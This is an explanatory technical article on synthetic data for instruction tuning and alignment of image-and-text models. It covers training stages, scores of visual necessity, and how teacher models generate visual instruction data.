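# Synthetic data for instruction tuning and alignment in multimodal models

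## How image-and-text models are trained, and what counts as synthetic data

A multimodal model, in the narrow sense, is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to read receipts and charts, describe photographs, work through geometry problems and operate software from screenshots. Developers begin with pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge from huge collections of text and captioned images. The next stage is instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests paired with the desired answers. Further training, usually called alignment, steers the model toward answers that the image supports and that users prefer, and toward refusing harmful requests.

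Much of the data for these later steps is synthetic, meaning that a model or a program made at least part of it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential example, a model called LLaVA that was tuned on conversations about photographs. GPT-4 wrote the conversations from captions and object positions. Generated data is cheap and plentiful, but its characteristic weakness is that an answer can be fluent and correct yet teach the model little about how words relate to pictures, because the model could have guessed it from the question. The central issue is therefore whether an example requires the model to use the image.

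### An encoder, a projector and a language model

Most current multimodal models have three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder, a neural network pretrained separately on images, divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the request as one sequence and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of about 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion.

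For an image x and a request q, the arrangement comes down to two lines:

Z = P(E(x))

p(a | x, q) = f(a | Z, emb(q))

Here E is the encoder, P is the projector and f is the language model. Z is the sequence of converted patches, and emb(q) is the sequence of word vectors for the request. The language model receives the two sequences concatenated. The second line gives the probability of an answer a.

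Training uses the same loss as ordinary language modelling. If the reference answer consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss for one example is

loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

and training adjusts the parameters to make its average over all examples small. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one to which it gives 0.1 adds 2.3. Only the answer's tokens count, and the request and the image serve as conditions.

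This formula doesn't compare the answer with the image. The image lowers the loss only by making the reference answer more probable. Suppose that, without an image, the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 after the question "What colour is the banana?" Even a perfect view of the banana can then lower the loss by only 0.05, so training barely rewards using the image.

The model in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) instead has extra cross-attention layers that let the language model use image features without placing them in the word sequence. Some developers also mix images into the language model's pretraining from early on. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), this could link the two kinds of input more closely, but it needs far more image-text data and can make early training unstable. In the designs relevant here, the loss is still computed on text, so the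 problem with the banana remains.

### Which parts learn at each stage

Training usually has two stages. In the first, vision-language alignment (distinct from alignment with human preferences), developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on captioned images. Liu and colleagues used 595,000 image-caption pairs for LLaVA. In the second stage, instruction tuning, they trained the projector and the language model together. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, describe the same two stages in several later model families, some of which also train the encoder in the second stage. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the loss stays the same between stages and only the set of trainable parameters changes.

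Not all projects follow this template exactly. *StepX-Edge* (2026), which describes a screen-reading model, also trains the language model during alignment. Large projects add a lot of training between the two stages. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes training only the projector at first, then all parameters on about one trillion tokens and on two trillion more, followed by a long-context stage before instruction tuning on about 500 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained only the projector throughout.

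*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the projector stage teaches rather little. Training on 10 to 20% of the standard 558,000 captioned images gave most of the benefit. The researchers then skipped the stage and computed a projector directly from summary statistics of the image features and the word vectors, with no captioned pairs. After normal instruction tuning, these models beat the standard recipe in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model, and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. The remaining gaps were mostly on images full of text. So the first stage puts image features roughly where the language model can use them, and the model learns most of the finer connections between words and what a picture shows from later data.

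Palacios and colleagues found that that work happens mainly in the language model's middle layers, where a text model already represents meaning. When they instruction-tuned only layers 6 to 16 of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the model kept 98.9% of the fully tuned version's overall score. Tuning only the other layers kept 93.7%.

A good score on an image test is weak evidence that a model has learned to use images. Lee and colleagues' system correctly answered 56.8% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with pictures. Without the pictures, it still answered 42.3% correctly, while random guessing would score 12.2%.

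### Three signals for training after pretraining

A supervised answer is a complete reply that the model learns to reproduce, token by token, under the loss above. A person, a stronger model (the "teacher") or a program can supply it. Supervised answers usually provide far more tokens than any other training signal. For example, the training run in *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens of supervised tuning data and 0.006 billion for reinforcement learning.

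A preference pair is two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, either directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), or through a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answer is marked as better.

A verifiable reward is a score given by checking the model's answer against a known result or rule, such as the correct number or the true position of an object. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the simplest form for image-and-text models, in which the score records only whether the final answer matches the known result. This form requires someone to supply only the result, not a worked solution.

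The usual algorithm for verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives each a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive Aᵢ and lowers it in answers with a negative Aᵢ, with a limit on how far one update can go. For example, if two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an Aᵢ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Kuaishou's team filters out such groups. The team also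 uses a successor, GSPO, which computes its correction for whole answers instead of single tokens.

*ThinkWise* (2026) points out that a final-answer reward gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model reasoned badly or misread the picture. *SIVA-RL* (2026) objects that all methods of this kind also lack a direct signal that a model with the right answer relied on relevant visual evidence. Lee and colleagues got around this by turning written mathematics problems into pictures. The accompanying text contained only a request to solve the problem, so the model could not work out the answer without reading the image.

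### Why ready-made data is scarce

The web has vast numbers of captioned images but very little that resembles instruction data, because people seldom post a photograph with a question, a careful answer and a follow-up. Captions are a poor substitute. In *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe web captions as noisy and too coarse to connect language with the details of an image, and long question-and-answer pairs as expensive for people to write.

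Writing instruction data by hand is expensive, and the LLaVA paper observes that the task is also poorly defined for crowd workers. A request to write a useful conversation about a picture has no obvious correct result, unlike a request to label the dog in it. One cheap shortcut is to put a stock request such as "describe this image briefly" in front of an existing caption. Liu and colleagues used such pairs for the projector stage, but judged them too uniform, and too thin in reasoning, for instruction tuning.

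Training data for specialised images is even harder to produce. An answer about a chart must match the chart's values, and an answer about a screenshot must identify the right button, so someone must check the data as well as write it. The survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this work as costly and uneven across domains. Existing datasets also often lack what developers now want. Kuaishou's team, for example, found that most contain only final answers, and used a teacher model to generate the reasoning.

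### What counts as synthetic

A workable definition starts from one question: which part of the example did a machine make? There are four main possibilities.

| What the machine made | Example | What may still come from people or the world |
|---|---|---|
| The text for a real image | A teacher model's conversation about a photograph | The picture |
| The image and the text | A chart that code draws from invented figures, with questions from the same code | The design of the program |
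| The text, with no image | Generated requests and answers for training the language model alone | Sometimes the topics or a few sample requests |
| Only the judgement | A model's mark on which of two answers is better | The picture, the request and sometimes the answers |

Lee and colleagues' supervised data is of the first kind. It consists of 131,072 conversations that another model, Kimi-K3, generated for images from 13 public sources. VLFeedback provides machine judgements. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes it as more than 82,000 pieces of AI feedback. The answers being judged usually come from models too.

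Rewritten captions are hard to classify as synthetic or not. Kuaishou's team improves web captions in two ways. "Recaption" has a model write a new description of the image, while "Remake" corrects the existing caption's grammar and expression without changing its meaning. Both produce machine-written text, but after Recaption every claim about the image comes from a model, including any mistakes. After Remake, the claims still come from whoever wrote the original caption, as long as the rewriting preserved the meaning. It makes sense to call both synthetic and to record separately where the claims came from. This is difficult with CapsFusion, a method that has a language model merge a web caption with a machine-made one, because one sentence may draw on both.

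The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) defines the category differently. The template, which providers of general-purpose models in the EU must use, covers data for training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", including through distillation and AI feedback. It excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, such as by adding text descriptions to images. Remake falls outside the category fairly clearly. Recaption is harder to classify, because a caption that a model learns to reproduce is also another model's output, and the template does not specify which rule prevails. The exclusion is unfortunate for anyone who wants to know whether a model's answers rest on what pictures show, because machine-written captions are one of the main ways a teacher model's errors reach a student model.

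When a plotting program draws a chart of last year's unemployment rates, the numbers are real and the image is synthetic. Because the program has the table, it can also produce questions with exact answers, though the chart may lack the untidiness of charts that people draw. The mathematics problems of Lee and colleagues similarly put existing text inside a machine-made image. For Kuaishou's counting data, the team cuts objects out of real photographs and pastes a known number of them onto a background, so the objects are real, the scene is artificial and the count is exact.

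The definition of synthetic data should exclude simple edits such as cropping or brightening a photograph, which alter the image but keep the old label. The lifecycle survey treats these as ordinary augmentation, but its own definition is still broad enough to include supervision that a model has only verified or curated. A human caption could therefore become synthetic by passing through a filter. It seems better to count a machine's judgement only where the model trains on that judgement. In reinforcement learning, the model always produces the answers that earn the reward, so counting them would make every such run synthetic. The definition should similarly be limited here, to depend on who made the problem and its reference result.

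### From seed to training set

The lifecycle survey describes the production of synthetic data in four steps. Each record has a text request u, a source z that is not plain text (an image, a chart, a screen), an answer y and optional notes r on matters such as origin and licence. In slightly simplified notation:

C = G(S, E, P)

D_syn = V(C)

D_train = I(D_human, D_syn)

The seed set S is the material from which generation starts. The generator G turns it into candidate examples C, using outside tools E and a set of prompts and formatting rules P. The verification step V filters, ranks or repairs the candidates. The integration step I mixes the accepted examples with human data and sets their format, their order and which of the training signals they are used for.

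The mathematics set of Lee and colleagues fits the scheme well. Its seeds were competition-style problems from a public collection, and its generator was a program that turned each problem statement into an image. For verification, GPT-5.6 Luna solved each problem from the image without access to the source answer, and the team kept only the problems that passed this check. For integration, the team held the remaining 16,384 problems back until supervised tuning was over, then used them for training with verifiable rewards.

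Each step limits the next. If a seed contains only a one-line caption, a text-only generator has no basis for a question about the small print on a sign, and a checker with the same caption cannot tell whether the answer is true. Integration is the hardest step for outsiders to judge. According to the survey, papers often describe generation in detail but give much less information about the ratio of human to synthetic data, the source of the rewards or the order of training, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

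Verification catches only the faults its designers thought to test for, so a check that the answer is correct will pass the question about the banana.

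## When the training text does not need the image

The question about the banana is one case of weak cross-modal supervision, in which a training example pairs a picture with text but gives the model little or no reason to connect them. This fault takes three forms. In a loose pair, the text is only vaguely related to the picture. Loose pairs usually come from web captions. The caption "Best summer ever" under a photograph of a harbour may be true, but it would fit many other photographs. In a redundant example, the text and the picture agree, but the model can work out the answer from the text alone. In a misaligned example, the text contradicts the picture, perhaps because an annotator made a mistake or a data pipeline attached the wrong file.

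Rewriting captions is the obvious way to repair pairs in which the text only loosely matches the image. For *POINTS1.5*, a model from the Chinese company behind WeChat, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) used CapsFusion to merge web captions with machine-made ones. They then kept the 20% of merged captions that a language model scored as most predictable. This filter uses only the text, so it can remove garbled captions but not fluent ones that are irrelevant to the image.

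Redundant and misaligned examples are harder to find, because they look like proper instruction data.

### Scoring an example with and without its image

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, proposed a score for what they call visual necessity, meaning how much the picture improves a model's prediction of the reference answer. For an image x, a request q and a reference answer a,

score = loss(a | q) − loss(a | x, q)

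The second term is the ordinary training loss. To compute the first, the researchers run the same model again in a "blind forward pass". They fill the image's positions with padding and mask them, so no information from the image can reach the answer. Everything else stays the same.

Three invented one-token answers, with natural logarithms, show how the score behaves:

| Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Loss without | Loss with | Score |
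|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.605 | 0.223 | 4.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.511 | 2.303 | −1.79 |

The first example is redundant because the model hardly needs the picture. In the second, the picture makes the reference answer 80 times as probable. In the third, it makes the reference answer less probable, as would be expected if the label were wrong.

The score is less informative for longer answers, because it averages over tokens and most tokens in a sentence have little to do with the picture. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, computed nearly the same measure token by token on LLaVA's instruction data, using a blurred image instead of a missing one. "Black" scored 6.08 and "standing" 5.10, while "the" scored 0.03. If one token in a ten-token answer scores 4.38 and the other nine score 0, the answer averages only 0.44.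 The selection method in *DICS* (2026) weights tokens by importance before comparing the two losses, which should reduce this problem.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the score with three real examples. The first scores −1.21, and its reference answers describe an indoor scene as outdoors and mention a happy woman on the left, though the picture has no woman in it. The second scores 0.21 and includes the question "Is the cow's horn large or small?" The third scores 3.47 and asks for descriptions of regions given only by their coordinates, which nobody could write without the picture.

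A cow's horns can be large or small, so the picture settles the question in the cow example. The example still scores low because the model would probably have predicted the reference answer without the picture. The score therefore depends on the model as well as the example, and it could be higher for a model that had learned less about cows.

The score therefore depends on both the example and the model. Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of LLaVA's image examples with the highest scores and, within those, trained only on tokens that scored above the same threshold. This left 38.5 million of the 58.6 million answer tokens when the scores came from the 7-billion-parameter model, and 12.1 million when they came from the 13-billion-parameter model.

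Negative scores are ambiguous for the same reason. Dong and colleagues read them as a sign of misalignment or noise, but a correct picture with a correct label will also score below zero if the model misreads the picture. Lee and Hwang found that scores on two established benchmarks, GQA and ScienceQA, tended to be negative. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this across a whole benchmark. More plausibly, the pictures often hindered the early LLaVA model they used for scoring, which had completed only the projector stage, more than they helped it.

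### From scores to a smaller training set

Taking the highest scores across a whole dataset would favour the tasks that depend most on pictures. Dong and colleagues therefore sort the questions into 20 clusters by meaning, discard every example with a score of zero or less, and take the best-scoring examples from each cluster. A multimodal model never sees padding in place of a picture during training, so the blind pass may distort the scores. Dong and colleagues argue that any systematic distortion cancels out when only the order within a cluster matters. That argument doesn't cover the cut-off at zero, because a uniform distortion would move some examples across it.

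The main experiment used LLaVA-665K, a mixture of about 665,000 instruction examples. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model trained on the selected 15% reached 100.2% of the full-data result, averaged over ten benchmarks, against 94.2% for a random 15%. Scoring and training together took 23 GPU-hours instead of 76. Ranking by the blind loss alone gave 95.6%, and ranking by the loss with the image gave 94.0%, no better than random selection. Ranking by the difference between the two losses, without clusters, gave 97.0%, so roughly half of the advantage over random selection came from using clusters to keep the tasks balanced.

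The selected 15% of Vision-Flan-186K, a collection of 186,000 examples from 191 tasks, reached 115.8% of the full-data result. Dong and colleagues conclude that much of Vision-Flan harms training. The separate scores make that conclusion less secure, because a better average need not reflect better use of images. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 74.5% on ScienceQA and from 46.0% to 57.1% on GQA, the two tests that rely on text by Lee and Hwang's measure. It fell from 69.6% to 65.0% on VQAv2, a general test of questions about photographs, and from 85.7% to 82.0% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture.

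Other evidence also suggests a smaller effect. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) uses a different method to try to select the same kind of example, and training on the 15% of Vision-Flan it chose beat training on the full set by 4.8%. *OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author as *VisNec*, reran VisNec directly on LLaVA's data. On nine metrics, some new and some scored more strictly, VisNec's subset reached 97.0% of the full-data result and a random subset reached 95.7%. The advantage over random selection had shrunk from 6.0 points to 1.3. The score seems to find somewhat better examples than chance, but the claim that a seventh of the data can replace the whole depends on which tests are used.

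Dong and colleagues also applied the method to three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model family, and reached 102.4% to 104.0% of the full-data results. This shows that the procedure works on several models. They also take it as proof that the score captures something intrinsic to the data, but each model apparently scored its own training set, so the experiment does not show that different models' scores agree.

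### Dropping the question, or learning to ask it

POINTS1.5 used a cruder test, which gave questions without their pictures to Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, and discarded every example the model answered correctly. This works only for questions with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice questions about diagrams. It also discards questions that the model answered correctly by luck. A model guessing at random among four options would answer a quarter of the questions correctly, however much they depend on the picture. VisNec's score avoids the guessing problem because it compares probabilities instead of marking a single answer right or wrong.

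Training on the filtered data made the POINTS1.5 model slightly worse. The team thinks this is because examples answerable from text alone help a model keep the abilities it had as a pure language model.

L2T, short for "learning to instruct", keeps all the examples and changes what the model learns from them. As Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, it adds the loss on the request to the usual loss on the answer:

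loss = −log p(q | x) − log p(a | x, q)

The added term matters in the banana example. A model can easily guess the answer "yellow" from the question, but it can't easily guess the question without the picture. Seeing that there is a banana makes "What colour is the banana?" much easier to predict.

Some requests include stock sentences that fit any image, such as "Answer with a single word". Zhou and colleagues exclude these sentences, along with the markers that separate speakers. In a test with a small model, L2T improved the average over eight benchmarks by 6% with all the request text included and by 11% with the stock sentences and markers removed. The extra computation was below 1%.

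The method made answers depend more on images. Zhou and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts an answer with the real image than with random noise, and this gap was 9% larger after L2T. Across five models, average gains on captioning ranged from 11.5% to 17.6%, while gains on general questions about images were only 0.2% to 1.5%. On one test, the rate of hallucination (statements that the image does not support) fell from 68% to 53%.

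Results by type of training data broadly fit the explanation. L2T brought an average gain of 21% with question-and-answer data, 10% with GPT-generated data and nothing with data about coordinates, where the requests are fixed templates filled with nearly random numbers. But the 21% comes almost entirely from one captioning test, on which the score rose from 16.9 to 29.7, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell slightly. VisNec, by contrast, ranks coordinate examples near the top because their answers depend heavily on the picture, while their requests reveal almost nothing about it.

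### Does such data teach a model to neglect images?

The worry behind all these methods is that many training examples can be answered without the image, that training rewards the easiest way to reach the answer, and that the model therefore learns to neglect the image. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The best-supported claim is that many examples can be answered from the text alone, though it is hard to say how many. When Lee and Hwang kept the top 70% of LLaVA's image data, they retained 98.4% of the examples that involve reading book covers but only 44.2% of those from GQA. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a more startling case from chest radiology, in which a text-only model with 3 billion parameters was tuned on the training part of ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal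 model in the comparison. It had the advantage of training on questions from the same collection, so the result is little evidence about medical common sense, but it does show that a dataset's wording can contain patterns that predict the answers. A model that has not yet trained on the dataset will miss many of these patterns when tested without images, so VisNec's score may understate how redundant an example becomes during training.

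Still, most examples get some help from their images. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) compared predictions from clean and very noisy images for 150,000 of LLaVA's generated examples, and the image had a positive total effect in most of them. Within the answers that a trained model writes, however, the image hardly changes the probability of most tokens.

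The mathematics only partly supports the claim about the easiest route. When the text gives away the answer, as in the banana example, using the image does little to lower the loss, but it doesn't raise it either. Experiments are needed to show whether training favors the text when either the text or the image would give the answer. The X-ray experiment can't show this because that model had no images to use.

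Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence that models learn shortcuts in ordinary training that fail on other data. L2T models had a slightly higher loss than ordinary models on answers to questions from the training data, but a lower loss on answers to document questions outside it. Overfitting would produce the same pattern, however.

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether models neglect the image. It uses 687 pairs of images, where both images in a pair come with the same question but a small difference between them changes the correct answer. For instance, they may differ in the number of tiger faces in a crowded scene or the angle of a mirror in a laser's path. Programs drew 515 of the pairs, and an image generator made the other 172 by editing existing mathematics problems. "Pair accuracy" is the share of pairs in which a model answers correctly for both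 images. Among pairs in which the model gets at least one answer right, the "collapse rate" is the share in which it gives the same answer for both images.

Among 24 models, the results differed enormously:

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |

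Kimi K2.6 is unusual in that its answers nearly always changed with the picture, but often to something wrong. An erratic model would also have a low collapse rate, so it is important to check how often answers change after edits to irrelevant parts of the image. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% and 40%, respectively, so some of its apparent sensitivity to the image was instability.

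Earlier text in a conversation can also make a capable model rely less on the image. When Qwen3.6-Plus received a second picture after answering a question about the first, it kept its old answer in 39.2% of cases. When the pictures were in separate conversations, its collapse rate was 6.8%, though the two measures differ slightly.

Models do neglect decisive details, some of them severely, but the newest ones tested do so much less. The cause is unclear. Collapse became rarer as the edits grew larger, which suggests that some models failed to detect the change. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate language priors (what a model would predict from the text alone) from memorised answers or errors of perception. The test also doesn't vary the training data, so it can't show that redundant examples cause the neglect.

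Lee and Hwang's experiment comes closer, because it changes the training and keeps the model's design fixed. After training on the selected examples and tokens, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model directed more of its attention to image positions in every layer. It also kept to the correct answer more often when the researchers added a false description to the picture, although its accuracy without the false text was about the same as before. Attention weights are weak evidence that a model uses what it attends to, but the second result is a change in behaviour. It supports the view that the make-up of the training signal affects how much a model relies on text.

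A result from Shen and colleagues complicates the remedy. They removed different tenths of LLaVA's generated data, trained a model on each remainder and counted the descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the picture. With all the data, the rate was 57.0%. Removing the least image-dependent tenth lowered it to 49.2%, as the argument predicts, but removing the most image-dependent tenth lowered it further, to 44.4%. Removing a random tenth lowered it to 52.8%. These are single runs, and a drop of four points from a random cut suggests a good deal of noise. The model also named slightly fewer of the objects that were in the picture. Still, Shen and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that examples full of visual detail also contain more mistaken detail, so an answer can depend strongly on the picture and still be wrong about it.

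### The case for keeping language-heavy examples

The best objection to filtering is that an example that teaches a model nothing about interpreting images may still teach it something else. A model can learn from a question about why leaves change colour in autumn even if the attached photograph of a maple adds nothing. Such examples can also help a model retain its reasoning ability and factual knowledge while it learns to handle images.

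The POINTS1.5 team's slight loss after filtering supports this, and so does one of Lee and Hwang's results. When they selected whole examples but not tokens, hallucination fell, but accuracy on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, dropped from 65.5% to 57.6%. They write that this version beat full training on all four benchmarks, but their own table shows it behind on two. Selecting tokens as well brought MMBench back to 66.3%. They also left LLaVA's roughly 40,000 text-only examples untouched, so even the successful version never relied on image-dependent data alone.

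The objection is sound for the text, but it does not explain why the text needs a picture. The maple question could be made text-only and still teach the same facts, without encouraging the model to ignore pictures. Neither the POINTS1.5 team nor Lee and Hwang tried this. They either kept the redundant examples with their images or removed them entirely, so their results do not show whether the images added anything useful to the text. A direct test would delete the images from the redundant examples, train on the remaining text and compare the result with both alternatives.

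## Writing instructions for real images

Filtering works only on existing examples, but researchers can also make examples depend on the picture when generating them. Their success depends a good deal on what they give the teacher model. The best-known method in 2023 gave it no picture, but by 2025 some researchers were giving it only a picture.

### A teacher without the picture

The versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT that Liu and colleagues used for LLaVA accepted only text, so the team represented each photograph with several captions and the coordinates of boxes around its objects. The photographs, captions and boxes all came from COCO, a public collection that people had already annotated. The team also wrote a few sample outputs by hand for the models to imitate, which were the only new human annotations in the project. The resulting dataset has 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000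 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning.

One of the photographs shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. GPT-4 received five captions, including "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV", and a list of boxes. Each box gives the positions of its edges as four numbers, which are fractions of the image's width and height. One person's box was [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694] and a backpack's was [0.384, 0.696, 0.485, 0.914]. From these numbers a text-only model can work out that the person is on the right and the backpack is lower and further left. The generated conversation includes a question about the type of vehicle, with the answer that it is a black SUV. That answer is supported by the captions, which mention a black vehicle and an SUV and were written by people who had seen the photograph.

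The generated description goes beyond the captions and boxes when it describes three people who "are all working together to pack their luggage". GPT-4 could count and place the people from their boxes, but nothing in the captions shows that all three were helping, and one of them might have been waiting for a lift. The guess is sensible, and a student model trained on it learns to make similar guesses. The generated text also lacks any details missing from the captions and boxes, such as the colours of the suitcases or a sign on the wall, unless GPT-4 invents them.

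The question in the reasoning example is what challenges the people in the picture face. The answer is that they must fit all their luggage into the SUV, and that so many bags suggest a lot of belongings. The student needs the picture to learn that there are bags and a car. Most of the rest follows from words already in the answer, so the student barely needs the picture for those later words.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on different mixtures of data to see what each kind contributed, then asked each version 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs. GPT-4 graded LLaVA's answers against those that text-only GPT-4 had written from the captions and bounding boxes. A score of 100 means that LLaVA and text-only GPT-4 received equal marks.

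| Training data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| No instruction tuning | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

The improvement from the fourth row to the third is the most informative. Adding only about 9,000 examples raised the overall score by 6.7 points, and even the score on conversation questions improved. Variety evidently mattered more than quantity. But the test questions came from the same procedure as the training data, and the grader belonged to the same model family as the teacher and worked from text descriptions. A student that guessed as GPT-4 would guess would therefore lose few points. The table is good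 evidence that LLaVA learned to answer like its teacher, but weaker evidence that it based its answers on the images.

### Teachers that receive the picture

Within months, OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision, which accepts images, made the workaround unnecessary. In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) objected that LLaVA's method made GPT-4 "imagine" the details of an image, which led to errors. They sent about 100,000 images to GPT-4 Vision with prompts adapted to each image's source, for example asking for the name and location of a landmark. The captions averaged 942 characters, compared with 609 for LLaVA's detailed descriptions and 52 for COCO's human captions. For a photograph of a railway station, the new caption includes the platform number and the wording of two warning signs. COCO's captions mention neither, so a text-only teacher model could not have included them.

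GPT-4 Vision was too expensive to use on every image, so the team trained its own captioning model on the 100,000 captions and used it to describe 1.2 million more images, which took about 44 GPU-days. Ten volunteers compared the two models' captions on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4 Vision's in 38.2% of cases and the team's model's in 35.3%, and found the captions comparable in the rest.

The team also replaced some of the detailed captions in existing tuning sets with their own, keeping the number of examples the same, which is a more informative test than adding data. Replacing 3.5% of the tuning data for LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's MMBench score by 1.3 points. The original LLaVA, with 14.5% replaced, gained 2.7 points. The new captions were longer, so the models also trained on more text, but the gains are hard to explain by length alone.

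GPT-4 Vision, the teacher model, embellished its captions even with access to the images. Its caption for a baseball photograph describes the spectators' faces as too blurred to show their expressions, then says the spectators add anticipation and excitement. The captioner trained on such text describes the batter with the phrase "the intensity in his eyes." These sentences are more polished than loose web captions but have the same fault, since they would fit almost any baseball photograph.

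*ALLaVA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach from captions to questions. In a single session, GPT-4 Vision described an image in detail, proposed five difficult questions, picked one and answered it. The description came first so that the model could use it alongside the image in the later steps. The team applied the full procedure to 469,000 web images. For about 195,000 images from Vision-Flan, they kept the existing questions and generated only captions and longer answers. Captions and question-answer pairs together came to 1.3 million examples.

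ALLaVA checked answers to 100 Vision-Flan questions by hand. Answers written after a caption were correct 84% of the time, compared with 78% for answers written directly, though with so few questions the difference could be partly luck. Vision-Flan's original answers were correct 88% of the time, which means ALLaVA replaced short human answers with longer ones that were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Any loss of accuracy may be acceptable, because one-word answers teach a model to give one-word answers.

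### Starting from the image alone

All these methods depend on a prompt that tells the teacher what sort of question to write, and a fixed prompt tends to produce similar questions. *Oasis* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, ICCV 2025) removes this prompt. A chat model processes a conversation as one long text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Oasis gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, followed by an image. The model continues with likely text, which is often a request that a user might make about such an image. The technique comes from Magpie, a method for text-only models. Unlike L2T, described above, which trains a student to predict the question from the image, Oasis has the teacher write the question.

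The raw output needs heavy filtering. Only 49.9% of it contained a request, and the rest was mostly captions. Models then scored each request from 1 to 5 on whether it was clear, made sense as language, matched the image and could be answered from the image. About half of the requests passed, leaving roughly a quarter of the original output. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight multimodal model, then answered the remaining requests, producing about 500,000 examples from images in Cambrian-10M, a large public collection.

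Adding this data to the training set of LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model, improved the average over 14 benchmarks by 3.1, 1.8 and 3.2 points with three different language models. The first of these gains, with the Vicuna language model, comes with a useful comparison:

| Data added to LLaVA-NeXT's own | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0 |
| Repeated LLaVA data | 53.7 |
| The Oasis images with their original annotations | 54.9 |
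| The Oasis images with Oasis requests and answers | 56.1 |

Most of the improvement, 1.9 of the 3.1 points, came from adding more images with ordinary annotations. The new requests and answers added the other 1.2 points, but their effect was uneven. Scores on documents and infographics rose by about two points over the original annotations, while the score on AI2D, a test of science diagrams, fell from 69.4 to 66.0.

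Filtering the requests raised the average from 53.9 to 54.9 for the same number of examples, but filtering the answers lowered it. Generating five answers and keeping the one in which the model had the most confidence lowered the average by 0.7 points. Keeping only answers that a model gave full marks lowered it by 1.6, though some of that loss may come from having fewer examples. The team argues that a good request to a strong model already tends to produce a good answer and that further filtering adds bias.

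A request generated from an image can sometimes be answered without the image. One of the showcase examples in Oasis starts from a screenshot of a healthcare company's website. The generated request is how to make the navigation bar "sticky", so that it stays in place as the page scrolls. The answer is a few lines of standard code that would work for almost any website. Oasis checks whether the image contains enough information for an answer, but not whether the question alone is enough.

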